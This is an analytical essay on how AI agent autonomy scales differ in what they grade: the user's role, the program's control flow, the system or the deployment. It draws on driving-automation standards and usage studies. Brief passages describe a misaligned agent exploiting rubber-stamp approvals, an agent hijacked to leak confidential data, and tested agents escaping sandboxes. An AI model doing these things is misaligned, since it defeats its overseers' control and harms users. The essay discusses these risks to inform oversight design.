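# What AI agent autonomy scales classify: the user's role, the program, the system or the deployment

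## What it means to attach an autonomy level to something

An autonomy level is a grade for how far a machine works without a person running it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces the idea, which is older than modern AI, from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely to the levels of driving automation that most people know from news about self-driving cars. In the past few years, researchers, companies and public bodies have written similar scales for AI agents, usually with about five levels that rise from assistance to full independence. These scales are not interchangeable, because they grade different things. "Level 3" may describe the job left to a person, the design of a program, the skill of an AI model or one company's use of a product, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

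### The parts of an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey from Duke University, compares definitions from two companies. OpenAI defines agents by their results, as systems that independently accomplish tasks for someone. Anthropic's definition depends on what controls the process, and covers systems in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) covers both with a broader definition, under which an agent is a compound software system, containing one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment.

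An AI agent is a compound system. Suppose a programmer asks one to repair a failing test. The model takes the request as input and proposes a next step, but it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The scaffold is ordinary code that calls the model, carries out the proposed step, feeds back the result and calls the model again. The tools are the functions that the scaffold makes available, such as a file editor or a web browser. The environment is whatever those tools can reach, which might be a disposable copy of the code or the company's live database.

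The last part is the user, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang define as whoever issues the initial request, human or machine. When a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. If the specialist asks a clarifying question, the chatbot is still the user because it started the exchange.

A "level 3" rating for the programmer's agent could describe the model, in which case it also applies to every other product built on that model. It could instead describe the scaffold, in which case it stays the same when the model is replaced. Someone worried about damage might rate the tools or the environment, since the same agent can do more harm in the live database than in a disposable copy. Someone designing the product might rate what the programmer has to do while the agent works. The rating could also cover all of these together, in which case it has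 to be reassessed whenever any of them changes.

### Unit and criterion

Anyone designing such a scale must choose a unit of classification, which is the thing that receives a level, and a criterion, which is the test that decides the level. For example, a restaurant can receive both a hygiene score and a star for its cooking, so one unit is judged by two criteria. A cook's food-safety certificate is based on much the same criterion as the hygiene score, but its unit is the cook, who keeps it when changing jobs.

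Most scales for AI agents state their criterion but leave readers to infer what they classify. This does little harm when everyone is discussing the same product in the same setting. It matters when someone uses a level outside the setting in which it was assigned, for instance when a buyer relies on a level that the developer assigned under other conditions.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

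The criteria draw on autonomy, capability and agency, which ordinary usage does not clearly separate. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Involvement can mean anything from direct control to light supervision. Capability is what an agent can accomplish, which developers usually measure as a success rate on test tasks. They formally define agency as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. When they compare pieces of software, though, they consider how much an agent can do to its environment, given its tools and permissions.

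Two example agents show how autonomy differs from agency. One can only call a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised. The other has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent has low agency and high autonomy, while the other has more agency and less autonomy. Anyone ranking the two on a single scale must first decide which property it measures. Removing a tool reduces an agent's agency, while adding an approval step reduces its autonomy.

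Autonomy is also separate from capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang note that an agent with excellent test scores still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Their central claim is therefore that autonomy is a design decision and does not automatically follow from greater capability.

The claim is sound for lowering an agent's autonomy but weaker for raising it. A developer can always add approval steps to a capable agent, but removing them from an agent that cannot finish the job without help leaves it to fail unsupervised, which is autonomy of a sort but not a useful one. The three authors allow that capability may influence autonomy. Other researchers tie the two closely. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets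 of test tasks.

### What the driving standard grades

Many of the agent scales take their structure, and some take their wording, from J3016, a standard first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The *Taxonomy* advises against the common practice of calling a vehicle a "Level 2 car" or a "Level 4 car". Its opening section says, "The levels apply to the driving automation feature(s) that are engaged", and adds that one vehicle may have several features that perform at different levels. The 2026 edition, published in September with new short descriptions of the levels, keeps the quoted sentence word for word. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to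 the same vocabulary, says that the levels describe "features in vehicles rather than the vehicles themselves".

In this vocabulary, a feature is something a driving automation system is designed to do at a given level and within given conditions. SAE International's examples include adaptive cruise control (Level 1), a traffic-jam feature that does all the driving on a congested freeway but needs a person to take over when the traffic clears (Level 3), and a parking feature that sends the empty car off to find a space (Level 4). In a car with all three, the level would change several times during a trip to the shops, and it would be 0 whenever the driver was doing everything. The recommended phrase for a car that has a Level 3 automated driving system (ADS) is "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle". The car is "ADS-operated" only while the system is doing the driving.

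The levels describe how driving is divided between the human, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature handles both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. A Level 3 feature does all the driving within its designed conditions, but a person must be ready to respond when it signals them to take over or when the vehicle visibly fails. A Level 4 feature doesn't need that person, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 feature is not limited to designed conditions and can drive in any conditions in which a human could.

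The feature's design determines these roles, whatever people do in practice. A driver who dozes off while a Level 3 feature is engaged is still, in the standard's terms, the user who must be ready to take over. Similarly, when a manufacturer tests a feature designed for Level 4 with a safety driver supervising constantly, SAE International holds that the feature is still Level 4 and that calling it Level 2 is an error. An analyst grading the deployment (this car on this road with this person watching) rather than the feature would have good reason to assign a lower level, and both grades would be correct.

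The level doesn't measure technical achievement either. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, and SAE International's engineers consider them an easier problem than a Level 3 feature that must work in mixed traffic and bad weather. They therefore ask that any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 be described by both its level and its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for.

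People who borrow the scale tend to overlook that the standard avoids the word "autonomous" altogether. According to the standard, the word hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help, and autonomy in law means self-government, which no driving system has.

### Why a feature is easier to pick out than an agent

SAE International can grade features because driving supplies what the grading needs. The task is fixed, to begin with. The standard lists six subtasks:

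- steering
- controlling speed
- monitoring the surroundings
- responding to objects and events
- planning manoeuvres
- signalling to other road users

The list excludes the choice of destination. It gives "part of the task" and "the whole task" definite meanings. Each feature also has exactly one operational design domain, however intricate, and the manufacturer knows what it is. A feature is either engaged or not, so at any moment it is definite which one is operating.

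The separation is partly a convention even here. The standard treats the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle as different actors, although it states that they may share processors and code. They are distinguished by their functions, which are clear because the driving task is clear.

General-purpose software has no such list. Asked to prepare a market report, an agent may search the web, download data, write and run a program and email the result, without anyone engaging or disengaging a feature along the way. It is unclear which of these activities would count as the feature. One could grade each of them, but the developer did not design them as separate products with separate operating conditions, and the agent may need an activity for the next request that nobody foresaw. Approval settings come closest to a feature one can engage, since they are explicit and a user can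 switch them, but they govern an open-ended range of work.

The boundary also moves after release. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that adding a tool that can alter a database creates new occasions when the agent may need approval, and that moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may create new tasks for it and its user to divide. Either change can alter how the agent interacts with its user and would invalidate the autonomy certificate they propose, a third-party document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Liu and colleagues, whose framework is for organisations that build agents in-house, also call for a new assessment whenever capabilities, tools or the context of use change.

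Their framework also shows how hard it is to say what kind of thing is being graded. They cite the driving standard as a model and sort agents into seven types, including coding assistants, knowledge assistants and tool-using agents. A coding assistant that queries a database through an outside tool fits two of these types. The assessor still picks a single autonomy level for the whole system, a practice SAE International warns against for cars. An organisation with hundreds of agents to register may have no other practical option, but the level then applies whatever the system is doing.

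### How the existing scales divide

In a September 2026 survey, Lassiter and Bent sort the existing autonomy scales by what each one centres on. They place a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel under the agent's task performance, the autonomy scale in Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence) under the agent's role, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five user roles under the user's role. The last two can be confusing side by side because both use the term "consultant", which refers to the AI at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale and to the human at level 3 of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's.

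This sorting is a useful start, but its categories overlap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels are supposedly based on task performance, yet each level also states how much oversight the person in charge keeps. More importantly, the sorting shows what a scale looks at but little about what it grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from the driving standard but changed the unit being graded. Their levels run from an AI system that can do a single automated task to one that can do all tasks without oversight. SAE International can refer to the whole driving task because it has listed the parts. No such list exists for a general-purpose system, so "all tasks" has no settled meaning.

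Sorted by unit instead, the published scales attach their levels to at least six things, and a coding agent at work in a bank has every one of them:

- The role left to the user is the share of planning, deciding and approving that stays with whoever made the request.
- The program is the agent's code, which a reader can grade by how many of its steps the model chooses and how many the programmer fixed in advance.
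- The system is the model, or the product built on it, graded by what it is able to do.
- A configuration is one fixed combination of model, prompts, tools and approval settings.
- A deployment is a configuration that a particular organisation or person uses for a purpose, in a real environment.
- A task or finished piece of work is a single job, graded by how much of it the AI did.

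## Rating the role left to the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels of autonomy by the user's role when interacting with the agent, from operator (L1) to observer (L5). The names describe the user, not the agent, so an agent whose user is an "operator" is the least autonomous.

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent turns to the user | What control the user keeps |
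|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user | The user, with help on request | Before acting on any suggestion of its own | Full control of the work |
| L2, collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Often, to share progress and problems | Editing the agent's work or taking it over at any point |
| L3, consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Mostly the agent | For expertise and preferences, and when it is stuck | Commenting, pausing and requesting changes |
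| L4, approver | The agent | The agent | Only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approving or refusing, and setting conditions for approval in advance |
| L5, observer | The agent | The agent | Never | Reading the activity log and using an emergency off-switch |

### One research agent at five levels

The paper illustrates the levels with an imaginary research agent. Its model can operate a computer through the screen about as well as OpenAI's computer-using model of 2025. Its tools let it click through programs, browse the web, run code and write documents. It shares an ordinary computer with the user. At every level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

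At L1 the user does the research and the agent assists. The user decides to start with published reports, and the agent suggests search queries when they open a search engine and summarises a report when they click a button. When the user moves on to a dataset and opens a code editor, the agent offers to complete lines of code. The user makes the judgements, such as which data source is more reliable. The authors recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill. Microsoft Copilot, as of June 2025, is one of their examples.

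At L2 the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. In the example, the user hands over the reading and summarising of reports but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. The two work in parallel and add their findings to a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall it notifies the user, who decides to skip the article. If it starts inventing references or repeating the same search endlessly, the user can take over and finish the task. (Confusingly, OpenAI's Operator product is one of the authors' L2 agents.)

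The L3 agent also proposes a plan, but the user can only comment on it. A user who wants to see the research questions before the data analysis begins can tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan without the analysis. As it works, the agent asks the user which areas of the literature to examine more closely and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and ask it to redo earlier work, but cannot take over. Because the two share a computer, the product's interface has to enforce that limit.

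At L4 the user lists the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website, before the work starts. The agent displays its plan for information only. It chooses sources and datasets itself, and interrupts the user when it needs a password or an API key (a code that gives a program access to a service). If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis so that it doesn't need one.

At L5 the user sends the request and gets back a finished report with code and charts. They can watch the log and shut everything down, but they can't even send a comment. The authors suspect that the risks outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody corrects them. They see possible exceptions where the material is so complex that human input would worsen the result, or where the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, and its mistakes can't affect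 anything outside it.

### Consultant or approver

L3 and L4 are the hardest levels to tell apart because at both the agent does nearly all the work and occasionally stops to ask the user something. The authors separate them by how the agent settles the format of a report. An L3 agent asks the user what the report should look like. An L4 agent has already chosen a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks the user to confirm it, offering other formats if the user refuses. The user at L3 is therefore a consultant who supplies something the agent didn't have, while the user at L4 is an approver who accepts or rejects a decision the agent has already made.

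The example doesn't quite fit the definition, which says that L4 agents contact the user only about blockers (failures they cannot get past, missing credentials and consequential actions). The layout of a report is none of these, and the user could easily ask for another layout afterwards. An L4 agent that followed the definition strictly would have written the bullet points without asking. The example still shows the difference between an open question and a request for confirmation, but a developer who followed it would build a product that contacts the user more often than the definition allows.

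### The case for grading roles

The best argument for rating the user's role is that developers can choose it. The research agent's model, tools and environment are the same from L1 to L5, and only the division of work changes. This is why Feng, McDonald and Zhang call autonomy a design decision. A lower level can make a better product. Someone who wants to learn how to analyse economic data gets more from the L1 version than from the L5 version.

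Usage data gives this argument some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the coding agent Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was steady, but if capability alone had driven it, it should have jumped when new models were released. Anthropic infers that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The measure is rough, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and the mix of users was changing. The figure also fell somewhat after mid-January. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain if autonomy and capability are the same thing.

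In the same data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approving any actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Many users changed their own role in the same product, which makes it harder to attribute that role to design alone. Anthropic's researchers accordingly say that the model, the user and the product together construct autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang could answer that each approval setting is a design with its own level. That seems right, but it would mean that a level describes a setting rather than the whole product.

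The user's role also tells developers which controls the product must have, which a capability benchmark score does not. An L2 agent needs a way for the user and the agent to hand work back and forth, and a view of progress that both share. An L3 agent needs an interface for feedback more detailed than yes or no. An L4 agent needs approval prompts and settings for when they appear.

Finally, the user's role can stay the same when the developer switches to a newer model. The product can still treat its user as a consultant, whereas a grade for the old model's skill is out of date. But the model partly determines when the agent consults the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A different model might ask less often. The framework allows for this, since a change of model can invalidate its proposed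 autonomy certificate. The specification of the role carries over, but someone has to check that the new model meets it.

### When the user is another AI

Since an agent's user can be another agent, the roles also apply within teams of agents. The authors think a team of only L1 agents would stall, because every agent would be waiting for someone to assign it a task. A team of L5 agents might hardly communicate, making it hard to steer or debug. The authors expect a mixture of levels, or many L2 agents, to work better.

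Because "user" is defined this broadly, the level is not a reliable measure of human control. If the medical agent keeps consulting its user, the chatbot, it is at L3, but the patient may never learn that it had a question. To find out how much a person is involved, one would have to trace the requests back to that person and rate every link on the way.

### Several roles in one job

A user can also have more than one role within a single job. Anthropic's researchers sorted the reasons why Claude Code stops work. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which resembles consulting. It stopped for credentials or access in 12% of cases and for approval or confirmation in 11%, both of which are typical of L4. When users interrupted it, 7% of the interruptions were because they wanted to take the next step themselves, as a collaborator would.

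"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" partly addresses how to rate an agent that gives the user more than one role. It says that agents at lower levels also bring blockers to the user, but seek consultation or collaboration as well. On that reading, the user's most involved role sets the level, so an agent that both consults the user and seeks approval is at L3. This settles many cases but ignores how often the agent involves the user, so an agent that asks one open question a week gets the same level as one that asks every five minutes.

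Rating the user's role works less well when users control planning and execution to different degrees. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). On the five-role scale, their share of planning suggests an operator or collaborator, but their share of execution suggests a consultant or approver. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because "planning" here includes deciding what counts as done, which users may do at any level when they write the request.

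*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. The pilot offered the five roles as answers to a question about autonomy, but participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. On that scale, differences between programmers explained 27.6% of the variation in answers, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. The respondents used a variety of agents, which may account for some of the differences between programmers. Still, the result suggests that if a developer designs an agent for one role, some users will want another.

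### Approving without reading

An approver who says yes without reading is in practice an observer. The authors list this "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open questions for L4, but offer no solution. They add that a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive user to get risky actions approved.

Later evidence suggests that the problem is common. Among the programmers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Among everyone else, 67% did, but the difference is not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues also found that people who granted more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often.

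Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested users' attention to permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, so ordinary users may do better, but they would have to refuse dangerous commands several times as often for approval to be a dependable control.

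Two other figures from the same announcement support the framework. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. The gap is an imperfect measure of attention, because most commands are harmless and rejecting a plan is an easy way to revise it. But it is consistent with the idea that people engage more when an agent asks about the direction of the work than when it asks only for approval. If so, users lose more oversight in moving from L3 to L4 than the numbering suggests.

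The automated check also shows a limit of the scale. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but it is not the "user" because it made no request. Replacing a person's approvals with the check therefore reduces user involvement and raises the agent's autonomy rating, even if the agent does less damage.

### Deciding what is consequential

L4 also depends on the agent stopping before consequential actions, which someone has to define. The paper acknowledges that identifying these actions reliably may be hard. As a partial solution, it proposes letting users set the conditions for approval before the agent starts.

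In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a version of this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group judged every action as it came up. Another group first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

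The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, they mostly said yes, and people had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who judged every action. The size of that gap is uncertain because nothing real was at stake and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters after random assignment had ended. It is clearer that letting users define "consequential" in advance does little if they postpone the decision.

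Rules also need software that recognises the actions they cover. Yan had a language model sort tools by their consequences and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels for regulated settings, suggests a way to narrow the problem. It treats reversibility as a property of the action, determined by what the tool does and what undoing it would take, regardless of who approves it. A developer could therefore assess reversibility without consulting the user. That assessment wouldn't cover everything, since a wrong figure in a report is easy to correct but may matter a great deal if someone acts on it first.

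It also matters who decides which actions are consequential. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues that "human oversight" lumps together three roles that differ in authority, timescale and competence. One of them includes setting the limits within which the machine may act alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's user is whoever made the request, which in a company may be a junior employee with no authority to decide which actions are consequential.

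### Tying the roles to evidence in crisis response

Others have nevertheless found the roles useful enough to adopt. Liu and colleagues use all five in their risk framework for companies. A more demanding adaptation comes from crisis response, where emergency services need maps of floods or damaged buildings within hours and agents can help produce them from satellite images. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, keep the five roles and agree that autonomy is a design choice. They add the evidence that an agent must provide before a service gives it each level:

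- **L1:** The agent finds images and answers simple queries. It must report when no suitable image exists.
- **L2:** It drafts a product, such as a flood map, for an analyst to edit. The draft must come with its accuracy and a map of the uncertainty.
- **L3:** It runs a workflow of several steps, with checkpoints. It must first give consistently correct answers on replays of past disasters, and decline when the data cannot support an answer.
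- **L4:** It produces a map ready for release, subject to human approval. It must first have agreed with human analysts during live emergencies in which the service released none of its output. Its claims must also hold up when someone re-runs the evidence behind them.
- **L5:** It acts without approval, but only on low-consequence subtasks such as screening images for cloud.

Consistency is measured here by pass^k, the probability that *k* independent runs of the same task are all correct. If an agent gets *c* of *n* runs right, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs from *n*. An agent that is right in four runs out of five has an accuracy of 80%, but its estimated pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%, and its estimated pass^5 is zero. An emergency service cares about pass^k because it acts on a single run and can't tell beforehand whether that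 run will be wrong.

Angelidis and colleagues re-analysed twelve published benchmark studies of agents that work with satellite images and maps, and concluded that current evidence supports only levels L1 and L2. Only one study repeated its runs, and only three included unanswerable questions. In one of those three, the model that did best on solvable tasks was worst at rejecting unsolvable ones. On a benchmark built from 45 real disasters, the best agent trailed an expert's sequence of steps by 7 percentage points on tasks needing two or three tool calls and by 56 points on tasks needing eleven or more.

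The twelve studies are a selection, and newer models outperform the ones they tested, so the accuracy figures probably understate what agents can do now. The missing tests are a more lasting problem, because a service can't tell how consistent even a better model is until someone runs the same task several times.

The original framework lets the developer choose the user's role and build the controls for it. The crisis-response version limits that choice by using evidence to set a maximum autonomy level. The limit also depends on the task, so the same agent could screen images for cloud at L5 while an analyst edits its flood maps at L2.

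## Rating how much of the program the model controls

Anyone who reads code can check how much of an agent's program the model controls, which is easier than finding out the user's role, since that can take usage logs or a survey. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, grades agents by the model's control in the documentation for smolagents, its library for building agents. *What are agents?*, a page in that documentation, defines an agent as a program in which the output of a large language model (LLM) controls the workflow. It calls the model's influence on the workflow "agency" and treats it as a matter of degree. Agency in this sense is different from how much an agent can do to its environment, since a model can control every step of a program that affects nothing important.

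Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) adapted an early version of the scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Their version has five steps, rated from no stars to four, and they argue that nobody should build agents at the top step. It rates a program by how much the model's output determines what the program does.

### Five versions of one program

The documentation's running example is a website that sells surfing trips. Suppose the site's developer builds the customer-help page five times and each time gives the model control of a little more of the program.

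The first version, `print_llm_output(llm_response)`, is a "simple processor" and has no stars. The model writes text and the program displays it. The same lines of code run in the same order whatever the text says, so the human controls everything except the wording.

A program with one star is a "router": `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()`. For example, the model reads a customer's message, and the program opens a search bar if the model decides it is a question about trips or a contact form if it decides it is a sales enquiry. The developer wrote both branches, so the model's only possible mistake is choosing the wrong one.

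The two-star version makes a "tool call": `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)`. The model picks a function from the developer's list, such as a weather forecast, and fills in the details, such as a particular beach and Tuesday. The developer still decides which functions exist and when the program calls one. Mitchell and colleagues' table is imprecise here, because it lists "what functions are done" under the human's control, while the pseudocode lets the model choose the tool. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an earlier post by the same authors, divides control more clearly. The developer controls the possible functions and when they run, and the system controls how they run. Oddly, the model therefore loses some control in moving up from router to tool call, since a router's model controls when each function runs.

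A "multi-step agent", written as `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()`, has three stars. The documentation's example is a customer who can come on Monday but has forgotten their passport, may be delayed until Wednesday, and wants to surf on Tuesday morning with cancellation insurance. No fixed branch covers that request, so the developer gives the model a weather service, a map service, the staff's availability and the company's knowledge base, and puts it in a loop that runs until the model's output marks the job as done. The developer decides which functions exist, but no longer knows which will run, in what order or how many times.

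At four stars, the model also writes the functions, as in `create_code(user_request); execute()`. If the developer never wrote a function to compare forecasts and travel times for ten beaches, the model can write one and the program will run it. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "fully autonomous agent", and their table lists only the system as in control.

### The case for grading the program

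A reader of the code can assign these levels without observing users. The level doesn't depend on whether the user acts as a consultant or an approver, or whether they read the prompts they approve. It can therefore be assigned before the product is released, and it doesn't change if users become careless. A better model in the same loop also gets the same number of stars. Other researchers have built on this approach, proposing to score autonomy from an agent's code without running it.

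The higher a system is on the scale, the less its developer can test in advance. The developer of a router can test both branches. With a tool call, they can test every function but not every set of arguments, and with a loop they can't test every sequence of calls. At the top step, some of the code doesn't exist until the agent is running. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers control the code the agent can use on the first four steps, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties, but an agent that creates and runs new code can open security breaches they did not foresee.

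This scale helps developers decide how much control to give the model. Smolagents' engineers believe that most real-life problems don't fit a predetermined workflow (InfoQ, 2025), but Hugging Face still recommends using as little agency as the job allows. If two fixed branches can handle every request to the surfing website, the developer should write those and leave the model out. Giving the model more control is worthwhile only when the fixed workflow fails too often. A user-role scale would not help with that decision, because the customer's role may be the same either way.

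### From control to risk

Mitchell and colleagues want the scale to help developers, but they also use it to argue that risks to people increase as users cede more control. To support this, they collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and identified 14 values that agents might serve or harm. For each value, they asked whether the underlying model poses a risk at every level of autonomy, and what happens as autonomy increases.

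| Value | Risk at every level? | Risk as autonomy increases | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Grows | Errors cascade from one step to the next |
| Consistency | Yes | Grows | Humans determine less of the behaviour |
| Flexibility | No | Grows | The agent can affect more outside systems |
| Humanlikeness | Yes | Grows | People may trust or depend on the system too much |
| Privacy | No | Grows | More breaches can happen outside human control |
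| Safety | No | Grows | The agent can create processes outside the guardrails |
| Security | No | Grows | New code can open unforeseen breaches |
| Trust | Yes | Grows | People rely on a system that can fail in more ways |
| Truthfulness | Yes | Grows | The agent has more say over what counts as true in its environment |
| Assistiveness | No | Mixed | It helps with more tasks but may replace workers |
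| Efficiency | No | Mixed | Accurate agents save time, but others create errors to fix |
| Equity | Yes | Mixed | Job losses may grow, though some agents could help retain staff |
| Relevance | No | Mixed | Results fit the user better but may reinforce biases |
| Sustainability | Yes | Mixed | Models use energy and water but may find new climate solutions |

By this count, risk grows with autonomy for nine values, and the picture is mixed for five. The marks are not very firm. The main text lists equity as mixed and humanlikeness as a growing risk, but a more detailed table in the paper's appendix reverses the two. The main text also says that humanlikeness has benefits and risks at all levels, which gives little reason to expect the risk to grow with autonomy.

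The total also deserves less weight than it seems to, because the paper has no category for a risk that shrinks as autonomy increases. It mentions bomb-disposal robots as a safety benefit. A robot that needs less human help could presumably keep more people away from the bomb, yet the paper classifies safety simply as a risk that grows with autonomy.

The mechanisms the paper describes are more convincing than its count. A guardrail covers what its designers thought of, so an agent that can invent new procedures may invent one that the guardrail misses. Steps that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. People are also more likely to trust a wrong answer from a system that is usually right. The paper also describes how one failure can lead to others. An outsider could hijack an agent, have it send out confidential information, and then use that information to damage the user's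 finances or reputation and to find further victims. The paper doesn't measure the relationship between stars and accidents, but these mechanisms don't depend on such a measurement.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks. They call on developers to adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways to override agents, and find ways to verify that agents stay within their limits.

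They also consider the case for fully autonomous systems. Supporters think these systems could teach us about human intelligence or compensate for human error, and that artificial general intelligence, which might be fully autonomous by nature, could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. The authors reply that humans should always keep some control, even over artificial general intelligence. This restates their position without showing that the same benefits would be possible if humans kept some control.

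The paper's closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example is a good argument for having people check a machine's output before they act on it, but a poor one for this scale. The warning computers wrote no code and chose no tools, and a modern language model that only displayed the same false warning would be rated a simple processor, with no stars. The danger came from what the warning might have set off, and a human check averted it, but the scale doesn't record either of these factors.

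### Control by the developer and control by the user

According to the paper, higher levels correspond both to less input from the user and to less code written by the developer. The two often go together, but they don't have to. A payroll program with no AI can pay thousands of people overnight without input from anyone, although its developer wrote every line. A coding agent can write every line itself and still wait for its user's permission to run each one.

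The thesis about risk concerns control that the user gives up, but the pseudocode mostly shows control that the developer gives up. This mismatch is the main weakness in the argument. Suppose one coding agent asks its user to approve every command, while another works overnight on a company's code with all approvals switched off. Both get four stars because, in each case, the model creates new code and the program executes it. The ratings therefore don't show how much control each user has given up, which is the difference that matters most to the thesis.

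Mitchell and colleagues could answer that the first agent doesn't belong at the top level. Their pseudocode goes directly from `create_code` to `execute`. A program that required approval would need another line, such as `if user_approves(code): execute()`, and the system would no longer be solely in control. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves the agent without a level. It isn't a three-star agent, because the developer did not write the functions it runs. The scale is based on what the model's output determines, and a person's approval is not part of that output.

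The scale is also a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do with a few powerful tools. Suppose a bank's agent can call only two functions, one that reads a balance and one that transfers money. It gets three stars if it runs in a loop and two if it makes a single call, though a single call is enough to empty an account. Even a router could do serious damage if one of its branches paid out a refund. Meanwhile, an agent that writes and runs code on a disposable computer with no network connection gets all four stars.

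Mitchell and colleagues give a similar example, warning that an agent connected to a bank account to make purchases could drain it. They put this under flexibility, where risk grows with the agent's level, but the danger comes from the connection to the account. The developer creates it by adding one function to the list, which doesn't change the number of stars.

### "Beyond predefined constraints"

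The paper defines its top step in two ways. The table describes a model that "creates & executes new code". The introduction defines fully autonomous agents more narrowly, as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". An earlier post by the same authors refers instead to code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer".

The longer definition makes the recommendation much more reasonable. The paper argues that complete freedom to create and execute code could let a system override human control. An agent doesn't have complete freedom if it may use only certain parts of Python or runs in a sandbox (an environment closed off from the rest of the computer). The same is true of an agent that has to wait for approval, if an approval rule counts as a constraint. On this reading, the recommendation doesn't call for withdrawing ordinary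 coding assistants.

But the phrase fixes the top step only by excluding almost every agent from it, since nearly all of them run under some predefined constraint, if only the permissions of the computer account they use. The coding agents it excludes don't fit a lower step either, because three-star agents are limited to functions that the developer wrote. The scale would need at least one more step, for agents that write code within limits, and that step would include most of the products that people argue about.

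Assessors would also find it harder to determine the level from the program. A sandbox or an account's permissions may be outside the agent's code, so the same program could be fully autonomous on one computer and semi-autonomous on another. The assessor would then be grading a configuration or a deployment. Someone would also have to judge whether the limits hold. In 2026 One Useful Thing, a newsletter about AI, described agents under test that left their sandboxes to reach Hugging Face's public website.

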